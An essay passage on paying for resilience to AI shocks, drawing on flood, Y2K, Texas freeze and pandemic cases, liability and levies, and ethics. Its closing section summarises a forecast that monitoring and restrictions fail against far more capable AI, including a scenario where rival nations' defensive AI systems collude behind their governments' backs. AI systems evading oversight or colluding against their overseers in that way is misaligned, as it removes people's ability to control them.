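The costs are much better known than the gains. An accountant can add up the price of a dike or the salaries of 8,500 people, but the number of floods, crises and attacks prevented has to be estimated with a model. Encouragingly, the costs were fairly low. Dutch flood protection takes about 0.2% of GDP, and the Basel Committee estimates that five extra percentage points of bank capital would cost less than half a percent of output. These figures suggest that a rich country can afford substantial protection against AI-related shocks too, but not that this protection would work as well as the earlier measures.

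People are also much more likely to remember preparation that worked than preparation that turned out to be unnecessary. The National Institute of Building Sciences gives the example of Anheuser-Busch, which spent $11 million strengthening a Los Angeles brewery before the 1994 earthquake and saved $2 billion, or about $180 per dollar spent. If the chance of such an earthquake during the life of the work was 5%, the expected return was about $9 per dollar, which is still excellent. But a fact sheet would not mention a company that did the same in a city where no earthquake came.

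This can make a bad investment look good. Suppose 20 towns each spend $10 million on protection that would save $60 million in a flood, and two of them are flooded. Those two towns can truthfully report that they saved $6 for every dollar they spent. But together, the 20 towns spent $200 million and saved only $120 million.

Some preparations have also done harm. In 1976, after an outbreak of swine flu at an army base, the American government vaccinated more than 40 million people against a pandemic that never came. The vaccine caused about one extra case of Guillain-Barré syndrome, a disorder that can lead to paralysis, for every 100,000 people vaccinated. Officials may have been right to act on what they knew at the time, but a fair estimate of how much resilience helps has to include their programme as well as the dikes.

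Another reason for caution in applying these cases to AI is that in all four, people paid after the shock. They knew roughly how bad it could be and which defences had failed, and few voters or shareholders still had to be persuaded that the danger was real. Advocates of AI resilience are asking for money before a comparable disaster, when estimates are less reliable and support is weaker.

The table leaves out the losses from waiting for a disaster to supply the evidence. The Dutch learned where their dikes were weak in the 1953 flood, when they lost 1,800 people and a tenth of a year's income. They had been warned. In 1939, the engineer Pieter Wemelsfelder published the statistics on which van Dantzig later built, and in 1940 a government committee accepted that flood heights had no practical upper limit, but the dikes were still too low in 1953.

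## Why do societies put off paying, and what has that cost?

Between the warning of 1940 and the flood of 1953, the Dutch had to survive a war and rebuild their country. Other governments have put off much cheaper protection without that excuse, partly because politicians rarely get credit for preparing for a disaster.

### Voters reward relief

From 1985 to 2004, the US federal government spent an average of $3.05 billion a year on relief after natural disasters and $195 million a year on preparing for them. In *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy*, Healy and Malhotra (2009) looked for an explanation in election results. They collected data on federal disaster spending, disaster damage and votes in almost every American county across the five presidential elections from 1988 to 2004. They compared each county with itself over time and removed nationwide swings, so that a county's usual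 politics or an unpopular president would not distort the result.

When relief in a county rose from $1 to $10 per person, the president's party gained about 0.77 percentage points of the vote there, or roughly one extra vote for every $27,000 of relief. Only payments to individuals, such as compensation for lost crops, had this effect. Spending on preparation brought no detectable gain in votes, even when a project was large or when the same president had started and finished it.

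Healy and Malhotra also estimated that spending 1% more on preparation over two election cycles reduced damage in the next cycle by about 0.105%. The extra spending came to $6.7 million and the avoided damage to $49.4 million, or $7.37 per dollar spent. Because protection lasts longer than one cycle, they put the full benefit at about $15 per dollar, assuming an interest rate of 4% and annual depreciation of 6%.

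The $15 is an average, and they expect the next dollar to prevent less damage because governments tend to start with the most urgent projects. The estimate is also imprecise. Their standard error implies a 95% range of roughly $1.60 to $13 for the damage avoided in the first cycle alone, though even $1.60 would justify spending more.

Gilens, Mendelberg and Short (2024), in *The Politics of Disaster Prevention*, argue that voters do care about prevention. They surveyed 2,932 American adults in 2021, and 69% wanted the government to put prevention ahead of relief, while 20% wanted the opposite. Most Trump voters and most people with little trust in government also chose prevention. The respondents were not a random sample, and they didn't have to pay for the prevention they favoured. But the researchers also found that ballot measures on disaster prevention, which do cost money, passed as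 often as other ballot measures.

Both studies could be right. People may want preparation and still not notice who provided it, because a stronger levee, unlike a relief payment, doesn't come with the provider's name on it. According to the 2035 Initiative's *Voters care about disaster preparedness just as much as relief*, legislators underestimate how much their voters care about preparation. This makes the problem worse, because politicians who think nobody is interested have little reason to publicise the levee.

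Interest also fades quickly after a disaster. In late 2006, a year after Hurricane Katrina flooded New Orleans, 30% of residents named repairing the levees and pumps as one of their top two priorities for rebuilding. By mid-2008, only 2% of the city's voters named flood protection as their top concern. The two questions differ slightly, but that is unlikely to explain such a large drop.

### The disaster that did not happen

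Preparation can be hardest to defend when it works completely. In the 1990s, many computer programs stored years as two digits and would have read 2000 as 1900. Programmers spent years correcting them. The US Department of Commerce estimated that this work cost about $100 billion in the United States, and the consultancy Gartner estimated $300 billion to $600 billion worldwide.

Very little went wrong on 1 January 2000. The United States briefly lost data from some spy satellites. In Sheffield, England, more than 150 pregnant women received wrong results from Down's syndrome screening because of a date error. But banks, power stations and aircraft kept working, and people soon asked whether the repairs had been necessary.

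Sceptics such as the Australian economist John Quiggin pointed out that countries that had spent far less, including Italy, had no more trouble than the United States, and that many small firms that had done almost nothing were also fine. Defenders of the repairs replied that those countries and firms relied less on old custom-written software and benefited from corrected products that bigger customers had already paid for. Probably each side was right about different machines. A bank could not risk losing track of everyone's interest payments, but an office could have fixed its fax machine after it printed the wrong date.

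The quiet New Year should not have changed many minds. Suppose someone thought there was a 50% chance that the repairs were needed, and that if they were, the programmers had an 80% chance of preventing serious trouble. After a quiet New Year, that person should still think there was a 44% chance that the repairs had been needed. But many people decided that the problem had been a hoax, which probably made it harder to raise money to prevent later disasters.

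### Waiting for others to go first

Firms also have a reason to wait because their safety depends on other firms. In 1988, a bomb destroyed Pan Am flight 103 over Lockerbie, Scotland. The bag that held it had come from another airline, so better screening of the bags Pan Am checked in would not have found it. Kunreuther and Heal (2002), in *Interdependent Security*, use airlines to explain how exposure to other firms' risks weakens the incentive to invest in protection.

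In their example, two identical airlines can each buy a screening system for 95, and a bomb would cost either of them 1,000. An airline that doesn't screen has a 10% chance of a bomb in a bag it checked in itself. If its partner doesn't screen, it also has a 20% chance of a bomb in a transferred bag. These chances are far higher than real ones, to keep the arithmetic simple. The table gives the expected cost to one airline:

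| | Partner screens | Partner doesn't screen |
|---|---|---|
| Airline screens | 95 | 295 |
| Airline doesn't screen | 100 | 280 |

An airline saves 5 by screening if its partner also screens, but loses 15 by screening if its partner doesn't. The two airlines can therefore end up with both screening, at a cost of 95 each, or neither screening, at a cost of 280 each. If neither screens, each would save 185 if they both started, but neither wants to start alone.

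Screening is worth less to an airline when its partner doesn't screen, because the model assumes that the first disaster puts the airline out of business and a second adds nothing to the loss. If p is the chance of a bomb in the airline's own bags, q is the chance of one from its partner, and L is the loss, then screening saves pL, or 100, when the partner screens. It saves only pL(1 − q), or 80, when the partner doesn't, because a transferred bag might have destroyed the airline anyway.

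Kunreuther and Heal (2003) note that a firm's incentive to protect itself can approach zero as the number of unprotected firms grows. For example, if an airline had nine careless partners and each had an independent 20% chance of passing on a bomb, the airline would face an 87% chance of disaster however well it screened its own bags. Its screening would then be worth only about 13% of what it would be worth if no partner could pass on a bomb.

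AI agents could put many firms in this position. For example, a hospital's AI agent might order supplies from the agents of nine other companies. The hospital can limit what its own agent may do, but a criminal who takes over a supplier's agent can still send false invoices or cancel a delivery of blood bags. Jackson cites a 2026 Deloitte survey in which only one in five companies using AI had a mature system for governing autonomous agents. If the hospital's suppliers are typical of those companies, about seven of the nine lack one.

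The model understates firms' incentive to protect themselves against smaller accidents. A firm can survive a false invoice and then a deleted database, so the losses add up. Protection therefore saves the firm 100 whatever its partner does, and both firms will buy it at 95. They may still buy too little, because neither counts the benefit to the other. If protection cost 150, neither firm would buy it, although each purchase would save the two of them 300 in total.

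In the airline example, a modest charge would be enough to change the outcome. If an airline had to pay slightly more than 15 for not screening, screening would be cheaper in every case, so both airlines would screen and neither would pay the charge. Heal and Kunreuther's later and more general paper, *Interdependent Security*, shows that a small group of firms can sometimes lead all the others to protect themselves. For AI agents, that group might be a few large cloud companies or hospital chains that refuse to deal with any agent that lacks permission limits and activity records.

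### Texas had ten years' notice

In February 2011, freezing weather shut down power plants in Texas, and the grid operator had to impose rolling blackouts for more than seven hours. FERC, the federal energy regulator, and NERC, which sets reliability standards for the North American grid, investigated and advised plant owners to insulate and heat exposed equipment, put up windbreaks and train staff for winter. Utility Dive reports that this advice eventually became voluntary recommendations, and Texas did not pass a law requiring plants to follow it.

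A worse freeze hit in February 2021. According to FERC and NERC's *The February 2021 Cold Weather Outages in Texas* (2021), plants failed so quickly in the early hours of 15 February that operators had nine minutes to rebalance the grid before more plants disconnected automatically, which might have blacked out the whole Texas grid. The operators prevented this by shutting off power to customers, and the cuts lasted almost three days. Estimates of how many people lost power range from 4.5 million to more than 11 million.

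FERC and NERC report at least 210 deaths, most of them connected to the power cuts. People died of hypothermia, carbon monoxide poisoning and illnesses that the cold made worse. The Texas health department later counted 246 deaths. BuzzFeed News compared total deaths that month with a normal February and estimated about 700.

Many of the failures were of a kind the 2011 advice had covered. Across Texas and neighbouring states, 81% of the breakdowns caused by freezing happened at temperatures the plants were specified to handle. In Texas, 26 generating units had no winter plan at all.

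But insulating power plants would not have been enough. Hartley, Medlock and Hung (2023), in *The Texas Deep Freeze of February 2021*, argue that no single problem explains the outage, and that a major cause was the failure to deal with risks in the fuel supply. Gas wells froze, and some of the power cuts hit wells and processing plants, which left power stations with even less gas. Like an airline with a careless partner, the owner of a well-insulated power station was still exposed to risks that others had failed to deal with.

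In *Cost of Texas' 2021 deep freeze justifies weatherization*, Golding, Kumar and Mertens, economists at the Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas, cite early estimates of $80 billion to $130 billion for the total loss, of which insurers would cover $10 billion to $20 billion. Their own calculation uses a much narrower measure, the value of the missing electricity to the homes and firms that would have used it, which they put at $4.3 billion. Assuming such a freeze comes once a decade, they conclude that Texas could justify spending up to $430 million a year on protection.

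They estimated that protecting new oil and gas wells would cost $85 million to $200 million a year, and that equipping all 162 gas-fired power plants would require a one-time expense of up to $95 million. Spreading the cost of equipping the plants over ten years brings the total to about $95 million to $210 million a year. This total leaves out wind turbines, and the plant figures come from a ten-year-old study. Golding told the television station KCEN that most owners couldn't know their costs until they asked for quotes.

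The case for spending depends on how often such a freeze comes and which losses count. The table gives the most worth paying each year if the measures prevented the whole loss:

| Loss counted | One freeze in 10 years | One freeze in 50 years |
|---|---|---|
| Value of lost power, $4.3 billion | $430 million | $86 million |
| Lowest estimate of total loss, $80 billion | $8 billion | $1.6 billion |

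By the narrow measure, a programme costing $210 million a year has to prevent about half the loss from a once-a-decade freeze to break even, and it can't break even if the freeze comes once every fifty years. Measured against the total loss, it needs to prevent less than 3% in the first case and 13% in the second. The narrow measure leaves out burst pipes, spoiled water supplies and deaths, so the bottom row is closer to what Texans lost, though the $80 billion figure is uncertain.

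### The masks that nobody replaced

The US government keeps emergency medical supplies in its Strategic National Stockpile. During the 2009 flu pandemic, it sent out about 85 million N95 respirators, masks that filter fine particles, from the stockpile. Congress and two administrations never paid to replace most of them. The New York Times reported in 2021 that anthrax vaccines had taken up nearly half of the stockpile's budget for most of the preceding decade.

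When Covid-19 arrived in early 2020, the US national stockpile held about 12 million N95 masks, some past their expiry date, and 30 million simpler surgical masks. That was about 1% of the 3.5 billion masks the health department thought the country might need in a year of severe pandemic. Nurses wore the same mask for days, and states bid against one another for shipments.

N95s cost less than $1 each before the pandemic, so replacing the 85 million would have cost under $85 million. They last about five years, so the government would have had to buy them twice by 2020. That spring, some hospitals were paying $5 or more per mask. But 85 million masks are only about nine days' supply by the department's estimate, so a refilled stockpile would have delayed a shortage only briefly.

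Spare manufacturing capacity would have helped for longer. The Washington Post reported that the department received plans in 2018 for a machine that could make 1.5 million N95s a day, but did not order it. In a year, it could have made about 550 million, or 16% of the estimated need.

### Why governments have neglected resilience to AI

In their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Kapoor and Narayanan give a reason that has more to do with government than with voters. Resilience to AI requires many bodies to act together. Congress has to pass laws and provide money, agencies have to cooperate and set up early warning systems, and thousands of schools, hospitals and small utilities have to get information quickly. Over the decades, the United States has added so many procedures and ways to block a decision that it coordinates badly.

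A president can restrict AI companies much more easily than build resilience, for example by invoking the Defense Production Act, which gives the government emergency powers over industry. Kapoor and Narayanan add that such restrictions are "morally satisfying", because the burden falls on the companies that create the risk. They fear that non-proliferation will therefore look attractive even where it works less well. As evidence, they note that as of May 2026 they had seen no concrete federal action on measures that people on both sides of the AI debate support, such as outside audits and legal protection for safety researchers.

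This explains slow progress in Washington better than in Texas, where the legislature could have ordered power plants to prepare for winter at any time after 2011. Cities and states can also build some resilience on their own. A city can rehearse a blackout without Congress, and California and New York have already passed laws on reporting AI incidents. The difficulty that Kapoor and Narayanan describe is greatest for protection that has to be national, such as monitoring for new diseases or helping hospitals that can't afford backups.

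### Commitments that last and commitments that don't

Voters forget disasters and governments change, so one answer is to bind future decision-makers while people still remember. Legal requirements have the best record. Dutch flood standards and bank capital rules have survived years in which nothing went wrong, although American regulators loosened some rules for mid-sized banks.

After the 2021 freeze, Texas finally required power plants to prepare for winter, with fines of up to $1 million a day. In August 2021, FERC approved a national standard requiring cold-weather plans (S&P Global, 2021). The following month, FERC's chairman promised in a statement not to let another report "gather dust on the shelf". Texas got through a cold spell at Christmas 2022 without rolling blackouts, but that cold spell was shorter than the 2021 freeze. Golding (2023), in *Texas electrical grid remains vulnerable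 to extreme weather events*, notes that plants and gas facilities still failed and that critical gaps remained.

Compulsory insurance has worked less well. Since 1973, American homeowners with federally backed mortgages in high-risk flood areas have had to buy flood insurance. Yet Healy and Malhotra cite research showing that only 20% to 27% of households in those areas had it in the mid-1990s. In 2012, Congress voted to raise premiums to match the risk, which would have discouraged people from building in dangerous places. Homeowners protested, and in 2014 Congress reversed many of the increases.

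An insurer could still help by refusing to cover a hospital that has never rehearsed restoring its records. But Kunreuther and Heal warn that insurance and liability won't necessarily produce enough protection. The hospital's insurer has no reason to reward it for protecting other hospitals, which may have a different insurer.

Politicians can easily cancel or divert money set aside for preparedness. In the late 1990s, FEMA, the US federal emergency agency, gave 57 communities up to $1 million each to prepare for disasters under a programme called Project Impact. The Bush administration cancelled it on 28 February 2001, the same day an earthquake struck near Seattle. People there credited the programme with limiting the damage. In 2010 Congress created a larger fund for public health, and two years later it took $6.25 billion of the fund's future money to help pay doctors.

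Congress tried a stronger design in 2018, when it let FEMA set aside an amount equal to 6% of certain disaster spending for preparation. This tied preparation to relief, which wins far more votes. FEMA cancelled the resulting grant programme in April 2025. States sued, and in December a federal judge ruled that the cancellation was unlawful. The law did not prevent the cancellation, but it gave the states a way to challenge it in court.

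Regular stress tests have lasted better, at least where failing has consequences. The Federal Reserve has tested the largest American banks since 2009 by calculating what they would lose in a severe recession, and banks that would lose more must hold more capital. By contrast, no rule required anyone to fix the problems found in Crimson Contagion, an exercise the US health department ran in 2019, a few months before Covid-19 arrived. In the exercise, an imaginary influenza virus from China killed 586,000 Americans, and officials found that the country could not make enough protective equipment and that agencies didn't know who was in charge.

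For AI, a government could require hospitals and water companies to show every year that they can run without their computers, and give those that fail money and a deadline to improve. It should be careful about writing particular technologies into the law, because they may be out of date within a few years. A hospital required to buy a particular kind of backup system, for example, may keep buying it long after criminals have learned to destroy it. Requiring the hospital to restore its records within two days would let it change its methods as attacks change.

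## Who bears the sacrifice, and is that fair?

A rule that hospitals must restore their records within two days of a cyberattack does not settle who pays for the backups. If the hospital pays, it may have to raise its prices or treat fewer patients. If the government pays, taxpayers share the cost. In both cases, the developer whose model made the attack easier pays nothing extra.

### Who pays and who gains

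The way protection is funded can change how much rich and poor people each contribute. If electricity companies add $85 a year to everyone's bill, someone who earns $30,000 pays 0.28% of their income, and someone who earns $200,000 pays 0.04%. With a 0.1% income tax, the first person pays $30 and the second pays $200.

Protection can be just as uneven. Van Dantzig's formula counts the value of the goods behind a dike, so a poorer region gets a lower dike. The Dutch standards of 2017 partly correct for this by aiming to limit the yearly chance of dying in a flood to one in 100,000 for everyone behind a dike. A similar minimum level of protection for AI could guarantee emergency care after an attack, even in towns whose hospitals have little money.

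When nurses practise with paper forms to prepare for a cyberattack, patients wait longer, and the people who need emergency care on the day of an attack benefit. Many people will be in both groups, but someone with a chronic illness waits longer every year.

Slowing AI hurts different people. If a diagnostic tool would prevent 1,000 deaths a year, a six-month delay means about 500 more people die, and they cannot benefit from safer hospitals later. Workers who would earn more by using AI also have to wait, while workers it would replace keep their wages for another six months. Delaying only models with strong hacking skills would put much less of this burden on patients.

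When people tolerate small failures, one organisation often suffers the harm while another learns from it, as with Hugging Face and OpenAI.

Later generations inherit whatever protection lasts. If the protection from backups and drills declines by 5% a year, nearly four-fifths of it is gone after thirty years, so most of the people who pay for it also benefit from it. A dike or a vaccine factory lasts longer, and a government can borrow to build one so that later taxpayers repay part of the cost.

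### Asking people to cope with dangers that others create

Social scientists have long worried that talk of resilience shifts responsibility onto the people in danger. *Resilience* (Walker and Cooper, 2018) describes how the idea moved from ecology into crisis management, finance and central banking. *Governing Through Failure and Denial* (Joseph, 2016) examines how aid donors such as the World Bank and the European Union use the idea. It draws on the philosopher Michel Foucault's concept of governmentality, in which governments influence people from a distance by getting them to manage their own conduct.

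In Joseph's account, donors describe the world as too complex to control and point out that earlier interventions went badly. They then deny that they have the ability or the duty to do much, which leaves poor countries and communities to adapt. A village might get training in how to survive a drought but no influence over the policies that make droughts worse.

Arena's *Against Resilience* gives an example from a rich country. Australia's prime minister, Scott Morrison, praised farmers for developing drought-resistant crops and called this climate action. He then said that Australia produced only 1.3% of global emissions and could not control the climate on its own.

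Joseph accepts that resilience gives people some real choices in their daily lives, and acknowledges that some scholars think it can break political deadlocks. *Resilience as the policing of critique* raises a different concern, that governments absorb criticism into the way they govern. An aid agency could invite the villagers to complain, use the complaints to improve its drought training, and change nothing else.

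The farmers would still be worse off without the new crops. The criticism is most convincing when someone could reduce the danger at a reasonable cost but uses other people's preparations as an excuse not to.

AI developers could easily treat AI's outcomes as fixed and leave others to adapt to them. Zaremba told Heath (2026), in *OpenAI's quiet co-founder steps out*, that "There is no way to align fire" and that people need to be resilient to the outcomes. Heath took this to mean that OpenAI is comfortable presenting AI's advance as inevitable. But unlike fire, each AI model comes from a company that trains it, chooses its safeguards and earns money from it. Electricity is a closer comparison, and wiring codes put much of the cost of electrical safety on the people who made and installed the equipment. Zaremba's programme does also fund research on making models safer, though, so he doesn't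 treat the outcomes as fixed.

Simons and colleagues note that technology companies have used the word "resilience" to promote their philanthropy and oppose regulation. They acknowledge the objection that this makes the technology seem inevitable and leaves everyone else to adjust.

*Hundreds of global technology experts call for resilience infrastructure and radical change* (Imagining the Digital Future Center, 2026) reports a survey of 386 experts, 45% of whom expected people to have little or no resilience to AI's growing role. The experts wanted institutions to carry more of the burden. Marc Rotenberg, director of the Center for AI and Digital Policy, argued that individuals can't realistically find bias and errors in complex systems on their own. If an insurer's AI wrongly refuses to pay for treatment, a patient can learn to write a better appeal, but only a court or regulator can make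 the insurer fix the system for everyone.

### When the developer is not the attacker

In an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Kapoor and Narayanan count it as an advantage that resilience "does not impose costs on AI companies". They argue that restrictions on releases burden companies that build useful tools instead of the criminals who misuse them, and that governments often restrict releases before anyone has shown that the harm will happen. Rules on developers also fail to reach many attackers. A gang abroad can run an open-weight model it downloaded last year, so hospitals must prepare for attacks anyway.

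Kapoor and Narayanan are right that hospitals have to take part in their own defence, but someone else can pay for it. If it is unfair to charge a developer for a criminal's actions, it is more unfair to charge a school, which did less to make the attack possible and earned nothing from the model. Kapoor and Narayanan want the government to provide funding, so taxpayers would carry much of the cost. Developers could contribute to that funding without holding back any models. The argument that developers shouldn't pay for criminals' actions also doesn't cover accidents like the break-in at Hugging Face, where OpenAI's own agents did the damage.

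In *The Costs of Accidents* (1970), the legal scholar Guido Calabresi proposed putting the cost of an accident on whoever could avoid it most cheaply. Suppose a developer could fix a fault in its AI agent for $10 million, while 5,000 hospitals would have to spend $20,000 each to protect themselves from it. The developer should pay, because the hospitals would spend $100 million in total. But a hospital should pay to replace its own weak passwords, whichever model an attacker uses to guess them, because only the hospital can do so cheaply.

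### Making those who create the risk pay

Many of the experts in the Imagining the Digital Future Center survey wanted developers to be liable for harm, meaning victims could sue them for their losses. Liability gives developers a reason to be careful and lets them decide how. But victims have to find out which model was involved and usually have to prove that the developer was at fault.

A company also can't pay out more than it owns. A developer worth $2 billion might have a model with a 1% chance each year of causing $50 billion in damage. The average damage is $500 million a year, but the developer can expect to lose only 1% of $2 billion, or $20 million, so it has no financial reason to spend $80 million a year on a safeguard that would remove the risk.

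Compulsory insurance narrows this gap. If the developer must carry $10 billion of cover and the chance of a disaster is 1% a year, the premium should be at least $100 million a year. The safeguard is then worth buying if the insurer cuts most of that premium in return. But the insurer has to estimate the 1% from very few past disasters.

American law handles a similar problem in nuclear power by pooling the risk. The owner of each nuclear power station carries $500 million of insurance, and if an accident causes more damage than that covers, all reactor owners have to contribute, up to about $16 billion in total. This gives them a reason to care about one another's safety. Because their liability is capped, the public still bears the risk of the largest accidents.

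A levy raises money before anything goes wrong, so nobody has to trace an attack to collect it. If developers sold $200 billion of AI services a year, a levy of 0.5% would raise $1 billion, or about $165,000 for each of the roughly 6,000 US hospitals. American oil companies have paid a few cents a barrel, with some interruptions, into a fund that cleans up spills when the polluter is unknown or doesn't pay. Another fund compensates people with certain vaccine injuries without making them prove fault, and its money comes from a tax on each vaccine dose of 75 cents per disease the dose prevents.

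Under a flat levy, a careful developer pays as much as a careless one, and developers who give their models away may have little revenue on which to charge it. Paying can also feel like buying permission to be careless. The economists Uri Gneezy and Aldo Rustichini reported in 2000 that the number of parents collecting their children late roughly doubled after six day-care centres in Haifa, Israel, began fining them for it. Developers should therefore remain liable for carelessness after paying the levy.

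Foundation grants don't require a new law, so they can start sooner. But the donor decides how much to give, to whom, and when to stop.

### A funder that owns shares in the risk

When OpenAI restructured in October 2025, the OpenAI Foundation received 26% of the company, a stake then worth about $130 billion. OpenAI's *Our structure* says the foundation will also get significantly more shares if the share price rises more than tenfold after 15 years. OpenAI's *Built to benefit everyone* presents the foundation's stake as a strength, because the more the company succeeds, the more the foundation can spend on philanthropy.

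The shares also give the Foundation a conflict of interest. At the 2025 valuation, a liability law that lowered OpenAI's value by 1% would cost the Foundation $1.3 billion, more than the minimum it promised to give away in 2026. Even a board that wanted hospitals to be able to sue AI companies would have a reason to hesitate. The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Why the $130 Billion OpenAI Foundation Has Other Nonprofits on Edge* (2026) reports that all but one of the Foundation's board members also serve on the company's board.

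Most large American foundations have to pay out 5% of their assets each year. For the OpenAI Foundation that would be $6.5 billion, but it is legally a public charity, so the requirement doesn't apply. Much of its wealth is also in AI shares. If an AI disaster caused investors to sell such shares, the Foundation could lose billions just as hospitals were asking for help. Eyes on OpenAI, a coalition of more than 60 organisations, wants it to diversify. One advantage of holding the shares is that they will probably be worth most if AI spreads quickly, which is when society will need more protection. Selling some each year would keep part of that advantage and limit the losses from a crash.

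California dealt with a similar conflict in the 1990s, when it let nonprofit health insurers become for-profit companies only after they preserved their charitable assets for the public. This requirement created several foundations independent of the insurers.

Much of the OpenAI Foundation's money is still worth having. An offline backup works whatever the donor's motives. Zaremba wants to pay for protective equipment and cleaner indoor air, which would help against natural diseases as well as engineered ones. Recipients can also remain critical. The Chronicle of Philanthropy describes a $450,000 grant to PICO California, a community organising network that belongs to Eyes on OpenAI. The grant put no limits on PICO California's advocacy beyond the usual ones for charities, and the network plans to keep pressing for more.

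The conflict is more serious when the Foundation pays people to judge OpenAI. Zaremba hopes to support independent institutions that evaluate the safety of models, but an evaluator who needs a new grant next year has a reason to be lenient. The Foundation could reduce the problem by giving a body it doesn't control ten years of funding at once. Brian Mittendorf, an accounting professor quoted in WTOP News' *OpenAI Foundation pledges $1B in grants* (2026), says people should look at the donations but also ask whether the product serves humanity.

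### Risks that people did not agree to

If nobody could expose others to a risk without their consent, a single objector could stop a hospital drill, and driving would be impossible. But a rule that allows any risk with a net benefit is too permissive, because it would let a company keep testing unreliable agents on the same town as long as everyone else gained enough.

In 2003, the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson proposed a condition between these extremes. Under it, exposing someone to a risk is acceptable only if the exposure is part of a fair system of risk-taking that works to that person's advantage. A hospital drill can meet this condition. Suppose a hospital switches off its records for one morning each year, and this gives each of 400 patients an extra one-in-100,000 chance of dying. The drill then causes 0.004 deaths a year on average. If the practice saves two lives in an attack that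 comes every twenty years, it prevents an average of 0.1 deaths a year. Hardly anyone knows in advance whether they will be in hospital on the day of a drill or an attack, so the drill lowers nearly everyone's risk of dying.

Philosophers disagree about how to weigh the interests of someone who does die. Some look at each person's chances beforehand, and others at what actually happens to them. The drill is defensible either way, because more people would die without it. But the two views differ on an AI product that makes life slightly easier for a billion people and causes ten deaths. On the first view, each person may have accepted a tiny risk for a small but certain gain, while on the second, ten people have lost their lives so that others could save a few minutes a day.

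Sven Ove Hansson argues that exposing someone to a risk is acceptable only if it is part of a fair system of risk-taking that works to their advantage. Tolerated AI failures often don't meet this condition, because the developer collects much of the gain while poorly defended schools and hospitals may be hit repeatedly. A compensation fund would make this fairer, though it would do little for people who died.

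### What people owe to later generations

The mathematician Frank Ramsey argued in 1928 that it is wrong to care less about people's enjoyment because they live later. He found that on this view a nation should save much more than anyone would normally suggest. John Rawls objected in *A Theory of Justice* (1971) that adding up welfare across generations could demand heavy sacrifices from earlier, poorer people for the benefit of later, richer ones, who can never pay them back. He proposed that each generation save what it would have wanted earlier generations to save until just institutions are secure, after which people only have to maintain them.

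Rawls's principle is a good basis for pursuing resilience because it supports paying to keep courts, hospitals and elections working through a shock. It gives much less support to sacrifices that would only make later people richer.

Leaving later generations a danger is also different from failing to leave them a benefit. A generation that spreads AI without protection resembles a factory owner who leaves poisoned ground to the next owner. Defenders of that generation can reply that it also leaves medicines and wealth that AI helped to produce. This reply is fair when money can make up for the harm, but later generations will have had no say in the exchange.

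Derek Parfit pointed out in *Reasons and Persons* (1984) that large policies change who meets whom, and therefore who is born. Someone born in 2080 might never have existed if people had slowed AI down in 2026, so she can't easily claim that their choice not to do so made her worse off. Parfit still thought that such choices could be wrong, and most people would agree that leaving a worse world doesn't become more acceptable just because different people will live in it.

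### Resilience in a bad state

Rawls assumed that the institutions people preserve are just, but unjust institutions can be resilient too. In 2003, the political scientist Andrew Nathan used the phrase "authoritarian resilience" to explain how the Chinese Communist Party had survived after the protests of 1989. He attributed its survival partly to more orderly changes of leadership and to channels for complaints about local officials, which let citizens get some problems solved without threatening the party's rule.

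Tauchnitz fears that AI could have a similar effect in democracies. People often demand change because something frustrates them, and AI can remove the frustration while leaving its cause in place. For example, a welfare agency might use software that wrongly rejects many applicants. If everyone has an AI assistant that rewrites rejected applications until they pass, people can cope, and few will campaign to replace the software. Officials can also blame the model for its mistakes, so that nobody seems responsible. Each step looks tolerable, but people may end up in a society that none of them chose. Tauchnitz presents this as a possibility and doesn't measure how often it happens. She also warns that people who are good at protesting but bad at coping can exhaust themselves.

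Measures meant to protect a democracy can also help end it. Article 48 of Germany's Weimar constitution let the president suspend basic rights in an emergency. After a fire in the parliament building in February 1933, President Hindenburg used it, at Hitler's request, to suspend freedom of speech, assembly and the press. The decree stayed in force until the dictatorship fell in 1945. A power to disconnect data centres during an AI attack could be abused in a similar way, for example to take an opposition newspaper's website offline.

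People who measure resilience can miss such a change completely, because the loss formula from the hospital example can be applied to any kind of performance but measures only the kind they choose to plot. If a government responds to an attack by restoring electricity within two days and permanently banning protests, a graph of electricity supply will show an excellent recovery, even though a graph of freedom of assembly would show a loss that grows every day. Anyone who calls the country resilient therefore has to specify which kind of performance they mean.

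Germany's 1949 constitution allows parliament to change most of its provisions with a two-thirds majority, but no majority may abolish the principles of human dignity and democracy. Laws on AI emergencies could follow the same approach. Officials might have the power to disconnect a data centre for up to 72 hours without a judge's approval, but they could never use that power to postpone an election.

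## Can resilience help against a catastrophe that allows no recovery?

Recovery depends on people who are still alive and in control. After an attack on a hospital, someone has to restore the records, reopen the wards and decide which patients to treat first. A power to disconnect a data centre for 72 hours is useful only while officials are still in charge. If an AI system kills everyone, or takes control in a way that people can't reverse, nobody will be able to do any of this.

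David Krueger (2026), an AI safety researcher at the University of Montreal, argues that "all other efforts at resilience are meaningless if humanity goes extinct". He was responding to the Imagining the Digital Future Center, which had asked experts how people could become more resilient to AI, and he complained that the questions assumed humans would still exist. He expects AI to surpass human intelligence in all areas in about five years unless people change course, and thinks extinction could be more likely than not. He wants an international ban on developing more powerful AI systems, and believes other measures can't bring the risk down to an acceptable level.

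Krueger's objection holds for futures in which everyone dies, but backups and vaccines keep their value in the others. Suppose a programme of preparation is worth 0.1% of GDP a year to a country that is certain to survive. To someone who sees a 60% chance of extinction before the programme pays off, it is worth 0.04%, which is still enough to justify it if it costs 0.02%. The objection is stronger against the idea that resilience could be the main answer to AI risk, because the programme does not lower the 60% chance of extinction.

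### Why people might get only one chance

People usually learn to handle a technology from its smaller disasters. The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* explains why that might not work with AI. The group, which forecasts AI development and wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, was replying to *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an earlier essay by Narayanan and Kapoor for the Knight First Amendment Institute. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to change society over decades, as electricity did, which would leave time to find and fix its faults. The group's argument for a much faster change runs roughly as follows:

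1. AI systems will take over the work of improving AI, so that each system helps to build a better one more quickly. The group expected this loop to begin within two to ten years.
2. Slow adoption elsewhere won't hold the loop back. A hospital may take years to approve a new tool, but an AI company can put its newest model to work on its own research at once.
3. The resulting systems will be far more capable than people. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that self-driving cars took more than two decades to develop, because companies could not safely rush each round of learning on real roads. The group answers that teenagers learn to drive in a few months, so a machine that learned as efficiently wouldn't need decades.
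4. Monitoring and restrictions that work on today's systems will fail against much more capable ones. Defensive AI won't help if it is hostile too. In the worst version of the group's scenario, the United States and China each rely on an AI system for protection against the other's, and the two systems strike a deal between themselves.

If all of this is right, people get "exactly one chance to handle the biggest risk of all". The group does think monitoring and restrictions can give people more time while AI systems are still close to human ability.

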